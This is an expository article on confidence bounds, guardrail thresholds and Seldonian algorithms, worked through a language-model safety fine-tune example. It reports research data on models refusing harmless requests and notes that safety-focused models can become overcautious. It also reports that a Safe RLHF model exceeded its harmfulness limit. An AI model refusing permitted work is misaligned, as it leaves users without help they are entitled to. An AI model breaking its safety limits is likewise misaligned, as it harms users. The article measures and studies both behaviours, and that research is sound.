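# High-confidence constraint satisfaction: confidence bounds and safety margins for guardrail thresholds

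## Why a measured value above the threshold is not enough

High-confidence constraint satisfaction means accepting a solution only when data give strong statistical evidence that it respects a stated limit. The solution may be a trained model, an engineering design, a rule for dosing insulin or a change to a website. The aim is to make one quantity, the *objective*, as large as possible while keeping another, the *guardrail metric*, on the right side of a limit, the *threshold*. Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, which describes product experiments at Spotify, gives the example of an online grocer that adds an express checkout. The grocer wants more completed purchases (the objective) without a drop in the average purchase size (the guardrail metric).

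A threshold on the guardrail is easier to choose than a weight that combines both quantities into a single score, because the threshold has the same unit as the quantity it limits. Nobody knows what the weight should be, and a wrong one can do harm in either direction. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) gave a small example in which a regression predicts the aptitude of job applicants, with a penalty when it overrates one group and underrates another. Half the right weight left the gap between the groups well above the intended limit, and double the right weight made the predictions needlessly inaccurate.

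### A safety fine-tune with a 90% limit

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on a smaller dataset) to refuse more harmful requests, but worries that it might also refuse harmless ones. The objective is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The guardrail metric is the share of harmless requests that it answers, with a threshold of 90%.

Researchers routinely measure this guardrail metric. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) calls it the compliance rate and defines it as the fraction of all prompts that receive a compliant response, as judged by a second language model. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, report its complement, the rate at which a model refuses benign prompts, for 21 openly available models. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that look dangerous, refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Llama-3-8B refused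 11.12% of the prompts and answered 88.9%, while Falcon3-7B refused 9.47% and answered 90.5%. A minimum compliance rate of 90% would therefore reject Llama-3-8B and accept Falcon3-7B, although their rates differ by less than two percentage points.

The limit in this example applies to an average over requests, so a simple count can test it. But an average leaves room for a model that answers 90% of all harmless requests and refuses nearly everything on one subject. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) sets a stricter kind of limit in its safety fine-tune, requiring the probability of a refusal to stay below a threshold on each safe prompt.

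The developer cares about the *true value*, the answer rate over all harmless requests that users might send, but nobody can observe it. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) starts its framework for machine learning from this problem: an algorithm never has the true performance of any solution, only an estimate from data. Here the developer draws a *held-out set* of 1,000 harmless requests at random, keeps them out of training, and counts how many the finished model answers. The estimate is that count divided by 1,000. The requests are kept out of training because a search can fit chance patterns in the data it uses. In their 2017 regression study, Thomas and colleagues warn that a penalized regression can show no gap between the groups on a small training sample and a large gap on new applicants.

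Relying on the estimate can lead to two errors. A *false pass* accepts a model whose true rate is below 90%, and a *false rejection* refuses a model whose true rate is 90% or higher. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to measurement in product inspection, uses the older names consumer's risk and producer's risk, after the party each error often harms. The *failure probability*, written δ, is the largest probability of a false pass that the developer will accept, often 5%.

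### Why optimized solutions end at the limit

Optimization tends to produce candidate models whose true rates are close to the 90% threshold, where a measurement error of one percentage point can change whether a model appears to pass. If the true rates were spread anywhere between 50% and 100%, few would be close enough to 90% for such an error to matter.

Suppose the two goals conflict, so that pushing the safety training further always makes the model refuse more harmful requests but answer fewer harmless ones. A model whose true rate of answering harmless requests is 93% then has three points of *slack* above the 90% limit. The developer can push further and improve the objective without breaking the limit, so the 93% model is not the best one available. The same reasoning applies to any rate above 90%, as long as the next step doesn't take the rate below 90%. The best feasible model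 is therefore at the threshold, or slightly above it if the training can only be adjusted in coarse steps.

Constrained optimization can estimate how much of the objective a solution loses by staying above the guardrail limit. Suppose φ(b) is the best objective value attainable when the guardrail metric must be at least b. When the objective and the guardrail conflict, φ(b) falls as b rises. The rate at which it falls is the Lagrange multiplier λ, or shadow price, which *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* derives as the slope of φ at the limit. A solution that keeps the metric above b by a small slack s gives up roughly λ·s of the objective. If λ is zero, the limit does not reduce the best attainable objective, and the metric may be well above the limit at the optimum.

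A satellite study shows both cases in one design. Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, maximized the working life of one of two telecommunication satellites that share a rocket. The optimized design had a life of 20.43 years and almost exactly reached two upper limits, one on the time the satellite takes to climb to its orbit and one on its propellant. It had ample slack on the other upper limits. When the engineers simulated the uncertainties in thrust, weighing and fuel gauging, the design broke the two tight limits in 50.45% and 50.30% of cases, and the slack ones in practically none. Moving the design back from both tight limits by one standard deviation shortened its life by about four months. The uncertainty here is in how the satellite turns out, while in the fine-tune it is in which requests land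 in the test. In both, a roughly symmetric error around a point on the limit falls on the wrong side about half the time. For engineering design in general, *Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (2016) states that the optimum usually lies at the boundary of the feasible region.

The evidence is mixed on whether safety fine-tuning involves such a conflict. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe helpfulness and harmlessness as often at odds, with safety-focused models becoming overcautious. Yet across their 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between refusing benign prompts and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032), and Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.80% of benign prompts while complying with only 0.16% of harmful ones.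 But that correlation compares models with different data and training, many of which could probably improve on both measures at once. Thorough optimization of a single model makes those joint improvements first, after which improving one measure worsens the other. The finding therefore gives some reason to expect slack in a carelessly tuned model, but little reason to expect it in a well-tuned one.

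More training data does not remove this kind of conflict either. In the applicant example of Thomas and colleagues, ordinary least squares favoured one group by 0.67 on a scale where aptitudes mostly lie between −3 and 3. The gap stayed at 0.67 with unlimited data, because the most accurate line favours that group.

### How often a passing estimate is wrong

The obvious test, a point-estimate check, accepts the model if it answers at least 900 of the 1,000 held-out requests. For a model with true rate p, the measured rate varies between random samples with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/1000), which is 0.95 percentage points at p = 90%. The binomial distribution gives the model's chance of passing.

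| True answer rate | Chance of passing the point-estimate check | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 3% (false pass) |
| 89% | 17% | 17% (false pass) |
| 89.5% | 32% | 32% (false pass) |
| 90% | 53% | 47% (false rejection) |
| 90.5% | 73% | 27% (false rejection) |
| 91% | 88% | 12% (false rejection) |
| 92% | 99% | 1% (false rejection) |

A model at exactly 90% meets the threshold but passes only about half the time (slightly more, since a count of exactly 900 is a pass). A model just below 90% passes about as often, and every one of those passes is false. At 89.5%, a model still passes nearly one time in three. The check works well at 88% or 92%, but an optimizer seldom leaves a model there. It usually leaves the model close to 90%, where the check is little better than chance. According to the OIML inspection guide, factories have the same problem. The risk of wrong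 decisions depends on the production process as well as the instrument, and it grows when the process turns out many items near the limit.

A larger test reduces the problem but does not remove it. With 100,000 requests instead of 1,000, a model at 89.5% has practically no chance of passing, but a model at 89.95% still passes about 30% of the time. The extra data narrow the range around the threshold in which the result is uncertain, so a model that passes wrongly misses the threshold by less. However narrow that range is, a search that ends right at the threshold ends inside it.

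Models trained under a constraint but without a statistical test have broken their limits in experiments. In the 2019 study, Thomas and colleagues tested two existing methods for fair classification under five definitions of fairness, and each method broke the limit under at least one. Chittepu and colleagues examined Safe RLHF, a training method that maximizes a learned score for helpfulness while holding average harmfulness under a limit. They tried five limits on a model with three billion parameters, and at the two strictest, the trained model exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. They ran only one trial per limit, so the results show that this failure can happen but give little evidence of how often.

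### Requiring the bound to pass

The developer can test a lower *confidence bound* instead of the estimate. This bound is computed from the same 1,000 answers and lies at or below the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ over repeated samples. The developer accepts the model only if the bound reaches 90%.

Requiring the lower confidence bound to be at least 90% keeps the probability of a false pass at or below δ. If a model's true rate is below 90%, it can pass only when the bound is above the true rate, which means the bound is wrong. A valid bound is wrong with probability at most δ. This argument holds however close to the limit the search ends, for a model at 89.9% as well as one at 70%. It assumes that the developer tests one model on fresh data, and it fails if the developer tests many models on the same requests and picks the best.

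A model that answers 910 of the 1,000 requests has a measured rate of 91%, which passes the point-estimate check. With δ at 5%, its lower bound is about 89.4%, so it fails the lower-bound rule. To pass, it would need a measured rate of about 91.6%. OIML calls this figure the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value, and calls the 1.6 points between it and the threshold a guard band. Under the lower-bound rule, a model whose true rate is exactly 90% passes about 5% of the time instead of 53%. The guide also notes that lowering one of the two risks raises the other. A model whose true rate is 91% should pass, but it now fails about 73% of the time, compared with 12% under the point-estimate check.

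The probability δ refers to repeated draws of the test data, not to the share of accepted models that are bad. If a search produced only models with a true value of 89.9%, below the threshold, the lower-bound rule would reject nearly all of them, but every model it accepted would be a false pass.

Another widely used rule, more lenient than the point-estimate check, is to ship a change when there is no evidence of harm. Schultzberg contrasts this with a stricter rule, which requires evidence that any harm is no greater than a stated amount. A model that measured 89% would pass the lenient rule, because a shortfall of one point on 1,000 requests could easily be due to chance. Teams at Spotify often begin with the lenient rule, which needs less planning, and almost all move to the strict one within a year.

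A *safety margin* is easily confused with a *tolerance*. A safety margin is a reserve on top of the threshold, as when the developer trains towards 92% to end safely above 90%. A tolerance is how much worse than a baseline the developer allows the model to be (Schultzberg's term is "non-inferiority margin"). If a model answered 94% before the fine-tune and the tolerance is four points, the threshold is 90% and there is no safety margin.

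The literature writes the lower-bound rule in two ways that differ only in sign. The first follows the example: the metric m must be at least b, and the test is whether a *lower* bound on m reaches b. The second comes from Thomas and colleagues, who call algorithms built to meet such constraints Seldonian. They define a function g that measures undesirable behaviour and require

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

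where D is the data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the solution it returns. Zero or less is acceptable, so the test is whether an *upper* bound on g is at most zero. Setting g = b − m turns one form into the other. For the model that measured 91%, the estimate of g is 90 − 91 = −1 point, which looks fine, and the upper bound on g is 90 − 89.4 = +0.6 points, which fails, exactly as before. When the guardrail is a harm to be kept low, the subtraction runs the other way: Chittepu and colleagues set g to the expected harmfulness minus its limit τ. The choice of bound has to follow the choice of sign. An upper bound on the answer rate, or a lower bound on g, gives the lenient test that lets a measured 89% through.

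## How to compute a confidence bound on a guardrail metric

If a model answers 910 of 1,000 held-out requests, the lower bound on its answer rate is 89.5%, 89.4% or 87.1%, depending on the formula, all with the same 5% failure probability. Formulas that make weaker assumptions about the data usually subtract a larger margin from the measured rate. These formulas apply when the developer fixes the sample size in advance; checking the result repeatedly as data arrive requires different, wider bounds.

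### Normal and exact bounds for a yes/no metric

The most familiar bound subtracts a multiple of the standard error, which is the standard deviation s of the individual results divided by √n:

lower bound = x̄ − z·s/√n.

Here x̄ is the measured mean, and z is 1.645 when δ is 5%. Each result is 1 (answered) or 0 (refused), so s is √(0.91 × 0.09) = 0.286, the margin is 1.5 percentage points and the bound is 89.5%. Student's t bound replaces z with a slightly larger number to allow for the error in s, but with 1,000 requests that number is 1.646, a negligible change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors of this kind for language-model tests with many questions. The University of Massachusetts tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* uses the t bound to decide whether a solution is safe to return. Both methods rely on the central limit theorem, under which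 the means of large samples are approximately normally distributed.

The Clopper–Pearson bound needs no such approximation for yes/no data. It uses the binomial distribution to find the true rate at which the chance of 910 or more answers is δ. At any lower rate, that chance would be smaller. With k answers in n requests, the bound is the δ-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, which is 89.4% for 910 answers. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula as a special case of a more general bound. The guarantee holds at every sample size and every true rate if the requests are independent random draws.

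The normal bound accepts a model that answers at least 915 requests, while Clopper–Pearson requires 916. A model with a true rate of 90% answers at least 915 about 6.1% of the time and at least 916 about 4.9% of the time, so the normal bound accepts it slightly more often than the allowed 5%. Wilson's score bound, another normal approximation, replaces s with the standard deviation that the results would have at the threshold, √(0.9 × 0.1), and also requires 916.

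### Bounds for any score in a known range

Many guardrail metrics are averages of graded scores, such as a helpfulness rating between 0 and 1, and the binomial distribution does not describe them. Hoeffding's inequality covers any independent scores in that range:

lower bound = x̄ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The margin is 3.9 points for 1,000 requests, however the scores are distributed. In the running example, the bound is 87.1%, and a model must score at least 93.9% to clear the threshold. For scores between a and b, the margin is multiplied by b − a.

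Hoeffding's margin is wide partly because it allows for the largest possible standard deviation, 0.5, which occurs when half the scores are 0 and half are 1. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) notes that the intervals do not narrow when the variance is lower. A normal bound with s = 0.5 would have a margin of 2.6 points instead of 1.5. The remaining 1.3 points of Hoeffding's margin come from guaranteeing coverage for every distribution in the range at every sample size.

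The empirical Bernstein bound estimates the variance from the data. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, gave the version now in common use:

lower bound = x̄ − √(2s²·ln(2/δ) / n) − 7·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The sample variance s² can underestimate the true variance, so the method uses part of δ for an upper bound on the variance. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), this is why the formula has ln(2/δ) where Hoeffding's has ln(1/δ). On the running example, the bound is 87.7%, barely better than Hoeffding's 87.1%, because yes/no results have the largest variance their mean allows. If the 1,000 results were instead graded scores with the same mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.1, Hoeffding's bound would stay at 87.1%, the empirical Bernstein bound would rise to 89.3%, and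 the normal bound would be 90.5%.

### Betting-based bounds

A betting bound treats the test as a game that nobody can expect to profit from if the threshold is violated. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and, before each request, bets part of the money that the model will answer, at odds that are fair if the true answer rate is 90%. If the gambler bets 22.5% of the money each time, every answer multiplies it by 1.025 and every refusal by 0.775. The average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.025 + 0.1 × 0.775 = 1 at a true rate of 90%, and it is below 1 at any lower rate.

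The gambler's expected final sum is therefore at most $1 if the true rate is 90% or lower. By Markov's inequality, the chance of finishing with $20 or more is at most 1 in 20, which equals δ. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence, at the 5% level, that the true rate is above 90%. After 910 answers and 90 refusals, the gambler has about $0.62, so the model fails. With 923 answers, the gambler would have about $24 and the model would pass.

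To turn this test into a confidence bound, the developer repeats it for every possible rate m, multiplying the money by 1 + ℓ(X − m) after each result X. The stake ℓ may depend on m and on earlier results, but not on X. The lower bound is the smallest m for which the money fails to reach 1/δ. In the running example, a constant stake tuned in advance for each m gives a lower bound of 88.6%.

Better stakes give tighter bounds. *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) shows that Hoeffding's bound corresponds to a constant bet, and that a constant bettor can reach the target and then lose the money again. This happened in a simulation of 1,000 yes/no draws with a true rate of 90% and δ at 5%, when a constant bet based on Bernstein's inequality was used to test a rate of 85%. The paper's method recalculates the stake from the number of draws left and the money still needed, and stops betting at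 the target. The recalculated version of Hoeffding's bound is never looser than the original. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) derives stakes that make the interval as narrow as the one from the normal approximation in large samples. Its guarantee requires only that each result has the same expected value given the earlier ones, so the data need not be independent.

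### A bound with both a guarantee and a normal width

For independent data, a bound that the statistician Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 also has the same combination of properties. The method adds a zero to the n scores, then repeatedly draws n + 1 random weights that sum to one, with all such sets of weights equally likely. Each draw gives a weighted average of the n + 1 values, and the lower bound is the δ-quantile of these averages. The extra zero allows for bad cases that the sample may have missed.

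*A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) conjectured that the bound is valid, and Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. The 2019 paper described the interval as the first with guaranteed coverage to be about as tight as Student's t. After the proof, Ming and colleagues showed that it is as narrow as the normal interval in large samples. UMass' *Advanced Topics* lists tighter intervals among the open problems for Seldonian algorithms because they would let the algorithms work with less data. For yes/no data, the bound equals Clopper–Pearson's. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) provides software that computes the bound in under a millisecond.

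| Lower bound, δ = 5% | What it assumes | Result for 910 of 1,000 | Measured rate needed to clear 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Independent scores in a known range | 87.1% | 93.9% |
| Empirical Bernstein | Independent draws from one distribution, known range | 87.7% | 93.1% |
| Betting, constant stake | Known range, same expected value given earlier results | 88.6% | 92.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson (Gaffke) | Independent yes/no results (scores in a known range) | 89.4% | 91.6% |
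| Wilson | Independent yes/no results, approximately normal | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| Normal or Student's t | Approximately normal sample mean | 89.5% | 91.5% |

For a yes/no guardrail, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives an exact guarantee and requires just one more answer in 1,000 than the normal bound. There is therefore little reason to use the normal bound when a false pass would be serious. There is even less reason to use Hoeffding's bound, which requires 23 more answers than Clopper–Pearson.

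Work on language models still commonly uses Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and betting bounds, and the choice affects what a developer can certify. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested systems that answer only when a confidence score is high enough. A system was certified if the bound on the average error among its answers, with δ at 10%, was below a target of at most 20%. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, Hoeffding certified 51, empirical Bernstein 72 and betting 80. None of the certified systems exceeded its target on the test data. At a looser target of 30%, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 combinations, betting 41 and empirical Bernstein 35. A looser target admits systems that make more errors and so have a higher variance, and the last term in empirical Bernstein then widens the bound more than the variance estimate narrows it.

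### When the normal approximation fails

With 1,000 requests and a rate near 90%, the normal bound is only slightly too generous, but it is less reliable on smaller tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated models whose true accuracy was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Many specialized benchmarks have only tens of questions per task.

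The normal bound fails more badly when the rate is near 0 or 1. If a model answers every request, s is zero, so the margin is also zero and the bound is 100%, even after only five requests. To find the worst case for scores of 0, ½ or 1, Abraham computed the coverage of several two-sided 95% intervals over a grid of 3,321 distributions. With 30 observations, the lowest coverage and the average width of each interval were as follows.

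| Interval | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 95.4% | 0.268 |
| Betting | 94.6% | 0.323 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 0.847 |
| Student's t | 31.4% | 0.251 |

The betting interval's coverage falls just short of 95% because of numerical approximation. The figure for Student's t matches a simple case in which 79 of every 80 scores are identical. In that case, 69% of samples of 30 contain only identical scores, which shrinks the t interval to a single wrong value. On average, the t interval is only 6% narrower than Gaffke's, which is a small gain for such a large risk of missing the true value.

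t intervals can be inaccurate for skewed data, such as costs or waiting times, even in large samples. For an exponential distribution, in which most values are small and a few are several times the average, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) reports that a 95% t interval needs about 5,000 observations before its error rate on each side is within 10% of the nominal 2.5%. On the same distribution, *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) found that t intervals from samples of a few dozen or fewer fell well short of their nominal coverage, while the better resampling methods fell only slightly short.

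If a sample happens to miss the rare large costs, its mean and standard deviation are both low. Both make the upper bound too low, so a system that exceeds the cost limit can pass. A distribution-free bound protects against this but requires a known maximum cost, and its margin can be wide. If a request costs $1 on average and could cost up to $100, Hoeffding's margin with 1,000 requests is $3.87, almost four times the average.

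Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide. That advice suits error bars on a leaderboard, where good average coverage is enough. A guardrail test needs the right coverage at its threshold, because optimization repeatedly brings the model close to it. Their simulations average coverage over all accuracies from 0 to 1, so a good result there does not ensure the right coverage at the threshold.

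### When no failures occur

Some guardrails limit a rare failure, such as leaking a password, and the test finds none. A system that fails with probability p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability equal to δ:

upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for δ = 5%.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the developer needs n trials without a failure, where 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 299. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 such trials. If the test allows one failure, the 1% limit requires 473 trials. The developer has to fix the number of trials before starting, because adding trials after a failure gives the system a second chance to pass.

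The other formulas work poorly when there are no failures. The normal bound on the failure rate is zero after any number of clean trials, while Hoeffding's bound falls below 1% only after 14,979. Wilson's bound falls below 1% after 268, but a system that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 6.8% chance of completing 268 trials without a failure.

### What counts as one observation

Every formula above depends on n, the number of independent observations, which can easily be smaller than the number of rows in the test data.

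**Repeated and related questions.** Test questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one text. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that fails a problem in one language will probably fail it in others. Miller adds the correlations within each cluster c to the usual standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_{i≠j} (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

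where s_i and s_j are scores in the same cluster and s̄ is the overall mean. On MGSM the result was 1.88 times the naive standard error, and on DROP, a reading test, over three times. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision, or n divided by the square of that ratio. For MGSM it is about 700.

Suppose the 1,000 harmless requests are 100 distinct requests, each in ten paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same request. The effective sample size is then about 180, and the normal lower bound for a measured 91% drops from 89.5% to about 87.5%. Using Clopper–Pearson doesn't correct for this correlation, because it also assumes independent results.

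A bound computed from clustered standard errors still relies on a normal approximation, and its coverage was too low on small tests in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. If the clusters are of equal size and the developer drew them at random, it is safer to average the results within each cluster and apply Gaffke's bound to the 100 averages.

A developer who asks the model the same question several times should average the answers and count the average as one observation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated answers reduce only the prediction noise. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance of the mean by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more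 than two thirds.

**Paired differences against a baseline.** When a guardrail limits how much worse a new model may be than the old one, both models should be tested on the same requests. Each observation is the difference between their results on one request. Suppose the old model answers 935 of 1,000 requests, the new one answers 910, and the tolerance is four points. Only the old model answers 35 of the requests, only the new one answers 10, and they agree on the rest. The measured change is −2.5 points with a standard error of 0.67 points, so the lower bound is −3.6 points, which is within the tolerance. Treating the two rates as independent would give a standard error of 1.19 points and a lower bound of −4.5 points, which is outside the tolerance.

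Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the data noise cancels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. Even so, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that many gaps between neighbouring models on two leaderboards were too small to detect once the analysis accounted for pairing, clusters and the number of comparisons.

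A paired difference can be −1, 0 or 1, so its range is twice as wide and Hoeffding's margin doubles to 7.7 points. Rescaling the differences to lie between 0 and 1 gives values of 0, ½ and 1, the case Abraham studied. Student's t therefore fails worst when two models agree on nearly every request, as they may after a light fine-tune, but Gaffke's bound remains valid. Among approximate intervals for paired yes/no results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Bonett and Price's, whose coverage never fell below 90% in its tests. The coverage of a tighter interval fell to 80% in the worst case.

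**Training seeds.** A training run's seed determines its random choices, such as the order of the data. To test whether one finished model meets the threshold, the developer can ignore the seed and treat each test request as an observation. To test whether the training method reliably produces such models, the developer needs to treat each run as one observation, so five runs tested on 1,000 requests each give five observations, not 5,000. By the zero-failure formula, the developer needs 59 runs that all meet the threshold to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs violate it.

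None of these choices corrects a biased grader: the bound covers sampling error in whatever the grader measures.

### Metrics built from several rates

Some guardrails combine several averages. A developer might require that the answer rates for English and Spanish requests differ by at most five points:

g = |r_E − r_S| − 0.05 ≤ 0.

The formulas for a mean do not apply directly to an absolute difference between two rates, because no single request gives an unbiased estimate of that difference. *Advanced Topics* describes a general solution by Stephen Giguere. The user writes g as an expression in simpler quantities, called base variables, each of which has an ordinary confidence interval. The program represents the expression as a tree with the base variables at the bottom, then works upward, computing an interval for each operation from the intervals below it.

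Suppose the model answers 940 of 1,000 English requests and 920 of 1,000 Spanish ones. All the base intervals must hold together with probability 1 − δ, so the program splits δ among them. Two intervals with two ends each leave 1.25% for each end. The calculation, with normal intervals for simplicity, then goes as follows:

1. The English rate lies between 92.3% and 95.7%, and the Spanish rate between 90.1% and 93.9%.
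2. For the difference, the highest possible value is the top of the English interval minus the bottom of the Spanish one, or 5.6 points. The lowest is −1.6 points.
3. The absolute value lies between 0 and 5.6 points.
4. Subtracting the permitted five points gives an upper bound on g of +0.6 points, so the model fails.

The split is safe even if the base estimates are correlated, because the chance that at least one bound is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. The same method handles sums, products and maxima, and also ratios if the denominator's interval excludes zero. Its generality costs precision. Interval arithmetic assumes that the English rate is at its highest just when the Spanish rate is at its lowest, which is unlikely for two independent samples. A bound computed directly on the difference puts the gap at no more than 3.9 points, and the model passes. (Each direction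 can use the full 5%, since the true gap can exceed five points in only one of them.)

It therefore pays to look for a simpler form of the constraint before building a tree. The F1 score of a classifier, for example, combines its true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Bowyer and colleagues note that F1 is not a simple average, and found that bootstrap intervals for it covered too little. But a guardrail only has to establish that F1 is at least some value b, which is equivalent to

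2(1 − b)·TP − b·FP − b·FN ≥ 0,

with TP, FP and FN as shares of all cases. The left side is an ordinary average, in which each true positive contributes 2(1 − b), each error −b and every other case 0. A single lower bound on that average, with the whole of δ, is enough.

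## Seldonian algorithms: a held-out test that may return no solution

A confidence bound keeps false passes rare only if the developer chooses a model before looking at the test data. A Seldonian algorithm builds that order into training. It searches for a solution on one part of the data, tests that solution on the rest, and returns it only if a confidence bound satisfies the limit. Otherwise, it returns *no solution found* (NSF). The name refers to Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* whose predictions hold only with high probability.

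### The constraint applies to the algorithm

Standard machine learning looks for a solution θ, such as a set of model weights, that maximizes an objective. In 2017 Thomas and colleagues posed the *Seldonian optimization problem*, in which a designer looks for an algorithm a instead:

maximize f(a), subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every constraint i.

Here f(a) is the usefulness of algorithm a. Each constraint has the form given earlier, and the data D is the only source of randomness.

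The 95% probability applies to the procedure that returns a model. A different random sample of data could have led the procedure to a different model, and the constraint allows it to return a model whose true answer rate is below 90% for at most a share δ of the data sets that could have come up. The 95% can't describe one particular model, because its true answer rate is either at least 90% or not, so its probability of meeting the threshold is 0 or 1.

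In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues reject the approach of admitting every solution that the data support with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and then returning the best one. If the search covers many solutions, some bad ones will look safe by luck, and the optimizer may pick one of them. The probability of returning a bad solution can then rise to δ times the number of solutions, up to a maximum of 1.

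An algorithm is Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints. It only has to attempt to maximize f, because finding the best possible algorithm is usually intractable. The designer has to prove that the constraints hold for a class of functions g. The user then picks g and δ, without having to know which solutions are safe. UMass' *AI Safety* describes two ways for a user to specify g. A user can type a formula, such as one that limits the difference between the false negative rates for men and women to at most 0.1. Or a doctor can mark which past blood-sugar records show a dangerous low, without knowing which insulin settings cause one.

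The limit inside g can itself be a probability. For a classifier that screens tumours, g might be at most zero when the classifier misses no more than 0.1% of malignant tumours. The threshold is then 0.1%, and δ is the risk that unlucky data lead the algorithm to return a classifier that misses more.

### Origins in policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) applied the method to reinforcement learning before it was called Seldonian. In reinforcement learning, a solution is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. One of the paper's test problems was a policy that decides which advertisement each visitor to a website sees. A company can use logs from its current policy to look for a better one, but a bad replacement costs money. The user of the algorithm sets a minimum performance and a δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns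 a policy below that minimum is at most δ.

The logs come from the old policy, which makes the new policy harder to evaluate. A companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), gave a lower confidence bound on a policy's performance using data from other policies. The method multiplies the outcome of each recorded sequence of actions by the probability of those actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. A sequence that the new policy would produce twice as often therefore counts double, and the average of the reweighted outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance.

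Some of these weights are very large, so a few sequences can dominate the average and the guaranteed bounds are wide. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the 2015 algorithm found safe improvements from 900 recorded attempts with a distribution-free bound. Cross-validation during the search cut this to 400. With an approximate bound from resampling, as few as 50 were enough in some experiments. With δ at 5%, the algorithm wrongly accepted a policy in less than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never in the advertising problem, which used real data from a large company.

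The 2015 algorithm enforced a single constraint, a minimum level of performance. The 2017 paper extended the idea to other kinds of undesirable behaviour and other branches of machine learning, and introduced the name "Seldonian". The 2019 version, published in *Science*, added classification and a comparison with other fairness methods.

### The common design

The tutorial from UMass warns readers against thinking that there is one Seldonian algorithm, but most of them follow the same four steps:

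1. Split the data D at random into candidate data D₁ and safety data D₂. The 2015 algorithm and the 2019 regression algorithms put 20% in D₁ and 80% in D₂.
2. Use D₁ to choose a single candidate θ_c that scores well on the objective and looks likely to pass the test.
3. Use D₂ to compute an upper confidence bound on g(θ_c), with failure probability δ.
4. Return θ_c if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise return NSF.

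For the safety fine-tune, suppose the developer has 1,250 harmless requests. The developer can use 250 of them to train the model and choose between versions, but doesn't use the other 1,000 until there is one final version. If that version answers 920 of the 1,000, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 90.4% and the algorithm returns the model. If it answers 910, as in the earlier example, the bound is below the required rate and the algorithm returns NSF.

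The second step affects how often the algorithm succeeds. A search that only maximizes the objective often produces a candidate that fails the held-out test, so the usual algorithms search with a reserve, which a later section describes.

Some Seldonian algorithms don't split the data. If a short list of candidates exists before anyone sees the data, the algorithm can test all of them on the full data set and return the best of those that pass, but it has to divide δ among the tests. This suits a user with a few specific ideas for improvement. With thousands of candidates, each would get such a small share of δ that few could pass.

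### Why the guarantee holds

Let U(θ, D₂) be the upper bound computed from the safety data. For any solution θ fixed in advance, the bound is too low with probability at most δ:

Pr(g(θ) > U(θ, D₂)) ≤ δ.

The earlier argument for a single fixed model extends to the whole algorithm in three steps.

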